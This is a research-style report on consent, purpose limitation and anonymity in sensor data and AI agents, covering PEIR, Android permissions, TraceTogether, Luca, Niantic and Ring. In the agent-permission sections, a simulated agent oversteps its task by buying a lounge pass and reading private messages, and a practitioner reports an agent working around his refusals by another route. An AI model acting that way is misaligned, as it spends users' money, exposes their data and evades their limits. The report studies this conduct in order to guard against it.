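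People also misjudge what sensors can reveal. In Bluemusic, another project in the guide, participants didn't mind an accelerometer recording all day and the phone storing the readings indefinitely, because they saw a motion sensor as harmless. But researchers have shown that motion sensors can help track where a person goes. Participants could therefore know which sensor was on and still be wrong about what they were giving away.

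If participants can withdraw consent and delete their data whenever they like, other scientists may be unable to check published results. Stopczynski and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the data behind each publication, for checking only. Participants would have to authorise the copy, but once it existed they could delete only their newer data.

### PEIR and the substitute trip

PEIR, the application from Los Angeles that estimates its users' carbon footprint and exposure to pollution, tried to make location data easy to understand and partly reversible. *PEIR, the Personal Environmental Impact Report* (Mun, Reddy and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial with 30 users that began in June 2008. Users saw their trips on a map, coloured by environmental impact, and could open a trip to see what affected its score, such as time spent on freeways and the weather. By default, other users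 saw only a person's overall scores, not their locations.

Users could also delete a trip, which permanently removed its coordinates from the database. But PEIR did not recalculate the user's totals, so the trip still counted towards them. The team planned to delete all location data after six months unless the user chose otherwise, and was still looking for a way to remove deleted trips from backups.

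Deleting a trip doesn't help much if the gap is suspicious. Someone who normally shares their movements with friends may have to explain why Friday evening is blank. Mun and colleagues therefore designed "selective hiding", which replaces a sensitive trip with a believable one.

In their example, a user visits a restaurant on a Friday evening and wants to hide the visit. The software searches the user's earlier Friday evenings for a trip that would fit the gap and inserts a visit to a different place. It then adjusts the substitute so that PEIR's results hardly change, in this case by shortening the drive home to reduce the estimated carbon emissions and lengthening the stay to increase the estimated exposure to pollution. Finally, it notifies the user of the new route.

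The team compared this method with blurring, using a month of data from three people. Blurring had to move locations by at least 100 metres to hide the places that mattered to these people, and it distorted PEIR's results. When the software rounded positions to a one-kilometre grid, the carbon estimate for the example fell to zero. The substitute trip produced nearly the original figures.

Selective hiding lets people refuse without announcing the refusal, which few consent forms offer. However, it hides the real trip from the user's friends but presumably not from PEIR, which needs that trip to construct the false one. It also deceives people the user has chosen to share with. The team tested a prototype that ran separately from the live system, so there is no record of whether people would have used it or felt comfortable doing so.

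PEIR's usage records show that collection can easily continue after a user has stopped paying attention. One participant uploaded trips on more than 30 days of a two-month period but opened the website on only six. This is a single case from a small group that included many of the system's designers, who, if anything, had more reason than most people to check the website.

### Permission requests on phones

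Volunteers in these projects at least knew they had joined a study, whereas ordinary phone users decide whether to allow sensor access while trying to do something else.

*Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) reported an internet survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions when a user installed it. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the list. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

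For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues modified Android to record when installed apps used protected resources, and collected 27 million data points from 36 people. In interviews afterwards, at least 80% of participants said they would have preferred to block at least one request. Overall, participants wanted to block more than a third of requests.

A survey like Felt's can show whether people understand a permission, but not what an app later does with it. Wijesekera's method shows which requests people had allowed without realising. But participants judged those requests afterwards, when an interviewer had drawn their attention to them, and may have been stricter than they would have been in the moment. Android has since introduced runtime permissions, so Felt's 17% figure does not describe today's phones. The mismatch Wijesekera found is harder to dismiss,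 because one runtime permission can also cover many later uses that the user never sees.

*Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin et al., 2022) examined a situation closer to that of an agent with a microphone. In the study, 23 pairs of people held conversations while an assistant, which the researchers simulated in real time, listened and offered suggestions. It asked for permission to use a piece of information immediately after hearing it. Most participants were enthusiastic about the assistant despite the continuous listening, and they wanted control over its actions and their data. But they generally cared more about avoiding interruptions than about having detailed control over what it heard.

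Making these requests during a conversation solves a problem, because nobody knows beforehand what the conversation will contain. But the microphone has already picked up the words by the time the request appears, so the user is only deciding what happens to them next. The study is good evidence of how people react to such requests during a conversation, but it can't show what they would do after using the assistant for a year.

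### Rules that mostly said "ask"

People who dislike interruptions could set rules in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 adults in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same day of email, travel and other errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

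Some participants had to approve or refuse every action. For others, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. The remaining participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
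|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the time they saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

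Automatic review was only partly automatic. The model allowed eight necessary actions by itself and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants in that group therefore made the final decision on every overreaching action, so the experiment did not test whether a model would have refused them.

Participants left most decisions for later when they set their standing rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. Of the 148 overreaching actions that the agent carried out in this group, 133 followed the participant's approval and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without blocking any necessary action, but 23 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known what "never" would block when they set the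 rule, and keeping the choice open may have seemed sensible.

It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so much more when the agent asked. Part of the difference could arise because participants who had chosen "never" for a category got no requests in it. But this doesn't explain the result for the lounge pass. Of the 35 participants with standing rules, 31 received the request and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have bought the pass, compared with 32% of those who had to approve every action. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the groups differed in several ways at once.

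Not every approval is a failure of consent. Among the participants who decided on every action, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many people might welcome. Yan counted actions outside the assigned task as overreach, even if the participant would have wanted them. The results therefore show how well people kept the agent to its task, and only indirectly whether they understood what they were approving. A more worrying result is that participants reported a high sense of control with all three designs, including the one that blocked the least.

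The experiment's strength is that everyone faced the same actions, so the designs can be compared directly. Yan later recruited extra participants only for the standing rules, but the original random sample gave a similar result. The main weakness is that participants earned $10 for about 11 minutes' work, with no real money or messages at stake. They might be more careful with their own accounts, or less careful after months of similar requests.

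None of the seven overreaching actions used a microphone or a camera. The most relevant results are those for private messages, and they are not reassuring: 35% of those asked to approve every action let the agent read the messages, as did 74% of those whose rules led it to ask. But messages already exist, and the user may have some idea what they contain, whereas a microphone would record sounds that nobody has made yet. The experiment cannot show whether people would refuse requests to record more often, because recording feels intrusive, or approve them more often, because there is nothing specific to object to.

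### What experienced users do

Familiarity with agents does not seem to ensure that people read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, mostly for programming, and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said careful checking defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

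These are self-reports, and people probably overstate their diligence. The survey also recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not apply to practitioners in general. Interviews are better at showing why people decide as they do. The practitioners relied on a few quick tests, such as whether an action fitted the task, could do damage, or could be undone.

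Some of these tests would work badly for sensors. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant permission if the agent would only read something. This makes sense for a programmer's files, because reading a file doesn't damage it, but with a camera or microphone, reading is the main risk. In addition, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Users could therefore grant or refuse a request to use the microphone, depending on whether they saw it as a request to read something or as a request for private information.

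A refusal can also block less than the person intends. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting his limits. The researchers recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Someone who refuses a location request may mean "don't find out where I am", but the refusal only stops the app from using the phone's location permission. The agent might still work out where the person is from a photograph, much as the Copenhagen team could work out who was together after a student turned off Bluetooth.

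The study also casts doubt on learning from people's past decisions, as Wu and colleagues' predictor does. Practitioners often approved familiar requests out of habit or because they had a deadline. A system that treated those approvals as preferences would learn to repeat decisions people had made without much thought.

### Would better timing and wording help?

Defenders of user consent can reply that these studies mostly show the effects of bad requests. Felt's participants saw a list of permissions before they had used the app. Yan's participants had only four broad categories, so "ask" may have been a reasonable response to a crude choice. On this view, people would decide better if requests came at the right moment and described what would happen.

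Yan proposes showing users examples of the requests they would still receive if they chose "ask", and suggesting narrower rules after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one person. For actions that can be reversed, the agent could start a short countdown and proceed unless the user cancelled. The practitioners' study recommends that requests show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings if it can't. These ideas are plausible, but neither 2026 study tested them. A countdown would also suit a calendar entry better than a photograph, because a user who misses the countdown cannot undo what the camera has already captured.

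Medicine has a longer record of trying to improve consent. Stopczynski and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which only 60% of patients understood the purpose and nature of their procedure. Patients thought the forms existed to "protect the physician's rights". Later research found no clear benefit from simplifying the forms, and a conversation with someone who could explain the study seemed to work best. Nokia held individual sessions with 168 people in Lausanne, but a project with many thousands of participants could hardly do the same.

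An agent could in principle offer every user such a conversation, since it can explain a request and answer questions about it. But it would be explaining its own request, and an attacker who had hijacked the agent could make the explanation false. An explanation from software that the agent could not alter would be more trustworthy, although that software might have less information about why the agent requested access to the sensor.

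No wording can fully describe what a sensor will pick up or what someone might later infer from it. Stopczynski and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not fully know this either. They propose "Living Informed Consent", in which participants can change what they have authorised, see who is using their data and how often, ask for its deletion, or leave. The Copenhagen authorisations page was an early version. This approach lets people correct a decision as they learn more, but only if they go back and review it.

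The guide also describes an almost opposite approach, Open Consent. Volunteers in the Personal Genome Project agree that their data may be disclosed without restriction, and the organisers do not promise privacy or confidentiality because they cannot guarantee either. This approach is admirably honest and may suit people who want to donate their data to science, but it offers little to someone who only wants an agent to check whether a parcel has arrived.

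A more practical suggestion in the guide is to ask for consent to share a result instead of the raw data. For example, a participant might agree to share which cities she visits without sharing her raw location data. People can understand such a request more easily because it covers less information. Most people could sensibly decide whether to let their phone notify an agent when the kettle boils, provided the phone does no more than that. To decide whether to allow access to the microphone, they would have to imagine everything it might pick up.

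## Whether data stays within the purpose it was collected for

Someone can fully understand and agree to a request to share a single result, and still be wrong about what will happen to the data if a company or government keeps it. Secondary use is hard to guard against when people consent, because often nobody has thought of the second purpose yet. Secondary use tends to happen in one of four ways: the police demand the data, a company finds a new market for it, an update adds a feature that searches it, or a contractor leaks it.

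### Purpose limitation in European law

The GDPR restricts secondary use through a principle called purpose limitation. Under Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process it in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible: how closely it is linked to the original purpose, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and whether there are safeguards such as encryption.

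Suppose an agent photographs a doorstep to check for a parcel and mistakes the doormat for one. If an engineer at the company then looks at the photograph to find out why, that purpose is closely linked to the original one, and many customers would expect something of the kind. If the company sold the photograph to an insurer that wanted to know how solid the front door is, that use would fail on almost every point. Training the company's next model on the photograph is harder to judge. The company could argue that it is improving the same service, but the customer only wanted to know about a parcel, and the picture may show a neighbour.

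The rule is stricter for data that an organisation collected on the basis of consent. *Consent-driven data use in crowdsensing platforms* (Brahem, Scerri and colleagues, 2021) quotes the European Commission's guidance that any use beyond the original consent or the provisions of the law requires new consent. The compatibility test therefore matters most to companies that rely on another legal basis, such as a contract with the customer. Further use for scientific research or statistics generally counts as compatible if there are safeguards, and legislators can authorise other uses, such as investigating crime.

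### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore's TraceTogether became the best-known case of police access to data that a government had collected for another purpose. The app used Bluetooth to record which other users a person had been near. It encrypted this record, stored it on the phone, deleted it after 25 days, and sent it to the health ministry only if the person tested positive for COVID-19. In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that the data was "only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, 2020, *TraceTogether Programme*). By then 1.5 million people had downloaded the app voluntarily. Privacy worries had slowed uptake, but Inquirer's *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data* reports that almost 80% of residents eventually joined, after further assurances and a decision to make TraceTogether compulsory for entering places such as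 malls.

On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. The government answered in Tan (2021), *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code empowered them to obtain "any data" for an investigation. Balakrishnan admitted the next day that he had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave his earlier assurance. He explained in Balakrishnan (2021), *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, that to get the data the police had to order a person to hand over their phone, or the small token that some people carried instead. Storing data on the device kept it off a central server but did not protect it from someone with legal power over the device's owner.

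Encryption didn't prevent access to TraceTogether records, because the Singapore government's server held the information needed to decrypt them. Balakrishnan (2021), in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, told parliament that once the government deleted a user's registration details from that server, nobody could decrypt the data the user had exchanged with other devices.

The police had asked for the data once, after a murder in May 2020. They learned nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app, according to Tan's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021). The government still had to explain why it had promised something the law did not guarantee. On 8 January 2021, it wrote "We acknowledge our error" and announced a new law in the digital development ministry's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*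 (MDDI, 2021).

Parliament passed that law in early February, as Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) reported. It allowed public agencies to use the data only for contact tracing, except that the police could also use it to investigate seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) explains that these limits overrode other laws, so the police could no longer rely on the Criminal Procedure Code. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. The government also had to delete the data after the pandemic.

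The law gave the police less access to the data than the code had, but more than Balakrishnan had promised. During the debate, several members asked to add outrage of modesty and crimes against vulnerable people to the list of offences. Tan agreed that the data would help solve such crimes, but the government refused. The exchange shows how sensible requests can lead to scope creep. There would have been a good argument for adding each offence, but together the additions would have turned a health record into a general police database.

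The limits seem to have held. Shanmugam (2022), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, reported that the police had made no further requests by April 2022. Only 1,155 of the 4.9 million people enrolled at the end of April 2021 had asked to withdraw, but that isn't strong evidence that people accepted the change, because anyone who withdrew could have trouble getting into a mall. By 1 February 2024 the government had deleted the identifiable data from TraceTogether, except records relating to the murder case. The police will keep those indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), even though Tan had told parliament that they were of no use to the investigation.

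### Luca and the Mainz police

A clear legal ban is not always enough to keep data within its original purpose. Singapore's trouble began with a gap between a promise and the law, but Germany had such a ban and the authorities in Mainz broke it.

Luca was a private app that let people check in to restaurants and events by scanning a code. It held their names and contact details so that health offices could reach them after an infection. Both the venue and the local health office had to agree before a guest list could be decrypted, as DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) explains. The Infection Protection Act prohibited using the list for anything other than contact tracing.

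In late November 2021 a man suffered a fatal head injury outside a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, the police, in agreement with the public prosecutor, asked the health office for the restaurant's guest list from Luca, a Covid tracing app. The office supplied it, reportedly by simulating an infection at the restaurant (Murphy, 2022, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). The app's encryption worked as designed, but it relied on the health office to refuse improper requests. Luca's operator said it often received requests from law enforcement and routinely turned them down.

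Early reports said the police had obtained the details of 21 people, but the final investigation found more. LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (2023), the annual report of the state's data protection commissioner, describes a spreadsheet from Luca listing 48 people and 21 paper contact forms that officers took from the restaurant. The commissioner found that both had been obtained unlawfully and lodged a formal objection with the state's justice ministry. The prosecutors apologised to the people involved, according to The Local (2022).

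In LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), a press release from the start of the investigation, the commissioner found it worrying that the prosecutors and the health office either did not know the law or had ignored it. The first explanation is quite plausible, since legislators had changed the rule some time before. Afterwards, though, the ban gave the commissioner a clear breach to act on, unlike in Singapore, where the police had acted within their powers. The authorities conceded the breach within days of the first reports.

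### What exposure notification left out

The German government's own app could not have produced a guest list. It used exposure notification, a system that Apple and Google built into their phones during the pandemic. Each phone broadcasts random codes that change regularly, and nearby phones store them. A user who tests positive can choose to release the keys their phone used to generate its codes. Other phones download these keys and check for matches on the device, so no server holds a record of who met whom. 9to5Mac pointed out that nobody could misuse the system as the Mainz authorities did Luca, because it doesn't track locations. Apple and Google also barred apps that used it from collecting location data, so a government could not add location tracking later.

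Apple and Google's exposure notification system protected people from health authorities as well as from the police. A health office that relied on it alone received no list of contacts to call, could not see whether those contacts stayed at home, and could not tell that several infections had begun in the same restaurant. The BBC reported that Apple and Google blocked an update to the app for England and Wales in April 2021 because it would have asked infected users to upload the venues they had checked in to.

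Singapore wanted a list of contacts, so it kept its own system, TraceTogether. Under another of Apple's limits, iPhones suspended the app's Bluetooth scanning when it was in the background. Repeated talks with Apple produced no satisfactory solution, so the government developed a wearable device. According to MDDI, TraceTogether and other digital tools cut the average time needed to trace contacts from four days to less than a day and a half. The figure comes from a government defending its programme and does not isolate the app's contribution, but it suggests that health authorities using a system without central records gave up something valuable.

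Whether this was the right tradeoff depends on how much a few days matter in an epidemic and how likely misuse is. Apple and Google in effect decided for every country that used their system. A government could argue that it should have made the decision itself, but the companies' limit was harder for a government to relax under pressure.

### Pokémon Go and the new market for scans

Companies also change the purpose of data, usually without being ordered to. Players of Pokémon Go, a mobile game about finding imaginary creatures in real places, could earn rewards by filming landmarks with their phones. They had to choose to take part, visit the place and upload the scan. The game's developer, Niantic, used these scans to help build a "large geospatial model", which represents what places look like so that a device can work out its position from its camera images.

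*Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024) announced the model on Niantic's website in November 2024. After 404 Media published a story about the announcement, Niantic added an editor's note to the page saying that scanning is optional and that "merely walking around playing our games does not train an AI model". The same month, a Niantic executive who was asked about military use told an audience that "adding amplitude to war" would obviously be an issue.

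The games company Scopely then acquired Pokémon Go, while the model went to a new company, Niantic Spatial. The new company's website now lists the same announcement, Brachmann and Prisacariu's *Large Geospatial Model* (2024), under categories that include "Defense" and "Robotics". In February 2026, *The Large Geospatial Model Powering Embodied AI at Scale* (Hayden, 2026) described the model as intended for robots, augmented-reality glasses, phones and drones. By March the model was guiding delivery robots made by the company Coco, Fortune (2026) reported.

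In June, Taylor (2026) reported in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* that this AI might help drones find their position in war zones. Navigation by camera is useful to the military because it still works when the satellite signal is jammed. Niantic Spatial had an agreement with Vantor, a defence contractor. According to The Decoder, both companies said that Vantor had not received the players' scans, which Niantic had used to train its foundation models. Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that players had submitted the scans voluntarily under the terms in force at the time, that the game no longer shared data with it, and that scanning had ended.

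These statements answer the charge that Niantic secretly filmed its players, but they don't settle whether the players agreed to the later uses. Popular Science's *'Pokémon Go' players unknowingly trained delivery robots with 30 billion images* calls the players' contribution unknowing, while Niantic calls it voluntary. Both can be right, because a player who filmed a fountain for a reward knew about the filming but could hardly have foreseen that the footage would be used for the delivery robot, let alone the drone.

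Data is also harder to take back once a company has trained a model on it. The company can delete a scan from its servers, but it must also retrain the model to remove what the model learned from that scan. Handing over the trained model instead of the scans can protect privacy, because the model need not reveal any single player's video, but this matters much less to a player who objects to military use.

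The GDPR's purpose limitation may not help that player, because it applies only to personal data. A scan linked to an account is personal data, but a three-dimensional model of a fountain built from such scans probably isn't. Permission for an agent to use a camera would therefore need to cover both the pictures and what a company may build from them.

### Ring's Search Party

People mount Amazon's Ring doorbells and other Ring cameras outside their homes mostly to see visitors and deter thieves. Ring's Search Party feature also uses those cameras to search for lost dogs. PetaPixel's *People Are Freaked Out by the Ring Doorbell Camera Super Bowl Ad* (2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive as saying that when someone posts about a lost dog in the Ring app, participating outdoor cameras nearby begin looking for it. AI compares the footage with the missing dog's breed, size and fur. If a camera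 finds a match, its owner decides whether to tell the dog's owner.

MJLST's *The "Search Party" Backfire*, a law journal article, explains that Ring enrolled the owners of "participating" cameras automatically and that opting out took several steps. A PCWorld article reposted on longform.social in February 2026 also reports that Search Party was on by default for supported outdoor cameras. So Ring asked owners before sharing a match, but not before searching their footage. Asking protects them from unwanted disclosure to a neighbour, but by then Ring's software has already examined the recordings for a purpose they may never have heard of.

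Ring advertised its Search Party feature in a 30-second Super Bowl commercial in February 2026, which showed dozens of cameras scanning a neighbourhood for a dog. Many viewers wondered what else the cameras could look for, and Fortune (2026) described fears that someone could use the technology to track people. In the following week, nearly half of the social media conversations about Ring were negative, according to MJLST, and people shared instructions for turning the feature off.

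Within days Ring ended a partnership with Flock Safety, which sells surveillance technology to the police. Search Party, the feature that had caused the anger, had nothing to do with Flock, as the Associated Press pointed out in Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm is a bad idea* (2026). Several cities then ended their own contracts with Flock, though its technology had not appeared in the commercial. Public pressure can evidently stop a data-sharing arrangement, but it may not be the one people are worried about.

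In June of that year, a class action accused Ring of collecting visitors' facial data without consent through Familiar Faces, a separate recognition feature (Hale, 2026, *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*). In the autumn, Ring began to introduce encryption under which it holds the key to a recording for only 24 hours. After that, neither the police nor a new feature should be able to open the recording through Ring. Previously, according to MJLST, footage could remain available for up to 180 days. Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page otherwise highly critical of the company, welcomes the change as a big improvement.

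An agent could acquire a feature like Search Party just as easily. When a user lets an assistant read the photos on a phone to find a receipt, the operating system's permission covers the whole gallery. An update could then add a search for something else without triggering another permission prompt. OpenClaw's policy of keeping new commands inactive until the operator approves them would not prevent this, because the command that fetches the photos would stay the same.

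### Attaching terms to reused data

Collecting new data for every purpose would avoid these problems but waste effort and battery power. A noise reading that helps a city council enforce its rules may also help a sleep researcher. Brahem and colleagues therefore propose a platform that reuses readings only for tasks the contributor has agreed to.

Each task has a manifest, as the tools in AgentBound do, but this one describes how the data will be used. It lists the program that will analyse the data, the type of data it needs, how long people will contribute, and the minimum number of contributors, ℓ. Users accept or refuse each task. In principle this is close to a full grant, because naming the program states the purpose much more exactly than "to improve our services" does.

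Even if the platform records and respects every choice, someone may be able to combine the results of two tasks to work out a reading that its owner wanted to keep private. In the paper's example, ten people agree to a task that calculates the average noise at a location, and nine of them also agree to a task that displays individual readings along their journeys. If the average is 62 and the nine visible readings add up to 540, the tenth person's reading must be 80, because all ten add up to 620.

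Brahem and colleagues call their remedy ℓ-completeness. It applies to every group that can be formed from the overlaps and differences between the groups of people whose data goes into each task. Each group formed this way must either be empty or contain at least ℓ people. If ℓ is five, the example fails, because subtracting the group of nine from the group of ten leaves one person.

To meet this condition, the platform can group people with similar preferences and use each group's data only for tasks that all its members accept. This wastes some data that people were willing to share. With a third task added to the example, the ten people agree to 25 contributions in total. The simplest version of the method splits them into two groups of five and leaves ten of the contributions unused, but a better split would leave only five unused. An improved version that accounts for how the data is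 distributed increased both reuse and accuracy on data from a real crowdsensing app.

The method suits noise maps better than personal agents. Averaging can't protect a photograph of one person's whiteboard, though a manifest could still state that the agent may read the whiteboard and must then delete the photograph. The proposal also requires a fully trusted platform and leaves retention periods for later work. It would not have stopped the Mainz health office from misusing data, because the office had legitimate access and used the data for the wrong purpose.

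### The people who label the pictures

Even a company that sticks to its stated purpose usually shares data with contractors. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner took pictures inside people's homes. iRobot sent the pictures to Scale AI, whose contract workers label objects in images so that software can learn to recognise them. Workers in Venezuela posted some of the pictures, including one of a woman on a toilet, in private groups on Facebook and other sites, MIT Technology Review reported in December 2022.

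iRobot said that the robots were in the homes of employees and paid volunteers who had signed agreements, and that the machines carried a sticker warning about video recording. The purpose had not changed, since the participants knew that the images would help to train the robots. But some of them later told the magazine that they felt misled, because they had not understood that people would look at the images.

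The leak breached the contractors' obligations, so better enforcement might have prevented it, but it is hard to supervise many remote workers who can photograph their own screens. Blurring people before sending the images would have reduced the harm. Analysing the images on the robot would have avoided it, although somebody has to label pictures before a robot can learn to recognise what is in them.

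### What agent providers promise

Users of commercial agents depend on similar arrangements, and most can learn about them only from the provider's terms. In 2025, three large providers' consumer terms differed on data retention, human review and training, and any of the three providers may have revised its terms since.

Google warned Gemini users in its privacy notice not to enter anything they would not want a human reviewer to see. By default, it deleted a user's saved activity after 18 months. If a reviewer had read a conversation, Google kept it for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted it. Google still stored conversations for up to 72 hours when users turned off saved activity.

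OpenAI kept audio and video clips from ChatGPT voice conversations for as long as the conversation remained in the user's history, and normally erased them within 30 days after the user deleted it. It did not train on these clips unless the user chose to share them. By default, it did train on the text of consumers' conversations, including transcripts of spoken ones, though users could switch this off.

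Anthropic had not trained its models on consumers' conversations by default, but in August 2025 it asked users whether it could, with the switch already set to "on". It extended the retention period from 30 days to five years for those who allowed training. Asking people is better than changing the terms silently, but a preset switch probably produces more agreement than an unticked box would, because many people accept whatever a screen presents, as the Copenhagen students showed.

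These terms applied mainly to conversations. They presumably also cover a photograph that an agent takes and attaches to a conversation, so a single setting may control whether the company can learn from typed questions and from pictures of the user's kitchen. Separate settings would allow people to let the company learn from their questions but not from their sensor data.

Courts can also override the terms. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to erase. No consumer privacy setting could have prevented this. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

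## Whether removing names protects the people sensed

Companies, courts and police forces may keep or reuse data in ways nobody expected when a phone collected it. This would matter less if they couldn't tell whom the data was about, so participatory sensing projects tried to make readings hard to trace to people. They first removed names, and later blurred places and mixed people into groups.

### Pseudonyms and home addresses

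A phone can report its readings under a pseudonym instead of its owner's name. The server can still group one contributor's readings, for example to show people their own trips. In *A survey on privacy in mobile participatory sensing applications*, Christin, Reinhardt and colleagues (2011) reviewed more than 30 applications and found that nearly all recorded time and place, whatever else they measured. A few weeks of such records usually include the contributor's home, and a directory that lists residents by address may then reveal the name. They add that people share readings more freely when a pseudonym makes them feel protected, so a weak pseudonym could do more harm than good.

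Readings without coordinates can also identify people. *Privacy in Mobile Participatory Sensing* (Christin, 2015) gives the example of gait, which a phone's accelerometer can pick up. Contributors can also expose each other by accident. If one reports an exact position and another reports only a district, similar noise or pollution readings may reveal that the second was near the first.

In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) tested how well pseudonyms protect drivers. The 172 participants, recruited through Microsoft, kept a GPS receiver in their cars for at least two weeks. The best of four methods for finding a driver's home took the median position of each day's last stop before 3 a.m. For half the drivers, the result was within about 60 metres of the true address. Krumm then looked up the coordinates in a free online directory and got the right name for about 5% of drivers.

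The pseudonyms did little to keep that figure low. The directory listed only a third of the drivers under their own address, and the software that turned coordinates into addresses often picked the wrong house. Krumm expected both the directory and the software to improve.

Krumm also measured how much location data had to be deleted or coarsened to hide every home address from these methods. Deleting all points within 2 km of the home was enough, and so was rounding every position to a 5 km grid. How much either change harms a service depends on what the service does. A traffic service, for example, can do without the streets around a driver's home, but it can't identify which road a car is on if every position is off by kilometres. These distances probably don't apply exactly to other data, but they are a reason for caution about the 2 km grid that Android long used for approximate location.

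### Hiding people in groups

Under k-anonymity, every record a project releases must fit at least k people equally well. Christin and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A project can replace exact coordinates with a less detailed location, such as a district name, or replace each position with the average position of a group of k contributors. One system divided the map into tiles around Wi-Fi access points and merged neighbouring tiles until each normally held at least k devices. Phones then reported only their tile. Contributors usually have to trust a third party with their exact locations so that it can form the groups.

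Removing names does little to protect people in a group if they all share the fact they want to hide. Suppose a health project publishes records of asthma attacks by district, without names, and five participants live in one district. Outsiders can't tell which record belongs to whom, but if all five records show an attack, anyone who knows that a neighbour took part learns that the neighbour has asthma.

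Researchers call this a homogeneity attack. The l-diversity method, an extension of k-anonymity, counters it by requiring at least l different values of the sensitive detail in each group. This remedy is fairly crude, because different values can reveal the same thing. A group whose members visited three different cancer clinics has three different values, but everyone in it still looks like a cancer patient.

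### From two places to one person

Many people may fit a single location record, which helps hide the person it came from. But a location trace links many records from the same phone, and each new place rules out most of the people who fitted the earlier ones, so the remaining group may be far too small to hide that person.

A trace with no name attached can still show that a phone is in one American census tract at night, an area with roughly as many people as a zip code, and in another during the working day.

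| What an observer knows | Workers who fit |
|---|---|
| The phone spends its nights in the first tract | 1,500 |
| It also spends its working days in the second tract | 21 |
| The nights are all on one particular block | 2 |
| The working days are also on one particular block | 1 |

Only 21 people both live in the first tract and work in the second. Knowing just one of the tracts would seem to leave a person safely anonymous, because 1,500 workers live in the first and, say, 950 people work in the second.

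In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (2009), Golle and Partridge calculated how many American workers share the same combination of home and workplace. The median was one person when both places were identified by census block, 21 by census tract and 34,980 by county. About 5% of workers were unique even by tract. These figures are approximate because they come from synthetic records, which the US Census Bureau derived from data on 103 million workers. Golle and Partridge concluded that people would have to blur both places to the level of a county to stay anonymous.

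A person can be the only one who fits a trace and still not be named, because there may be no directory that links that home and workplace to a name. Golle and Partridge deliberately assumed that if such a link exists, someone will find it. Krumm's 5% figure shows how far practice at the time fell short of that assumption.

### Whether larger datasets help

In the best-known result on location traces, de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a mobile phone dataset. The points didn't have to be homes or workplaces. An observer might get them from geotagged posts or by seeing someone make a call.

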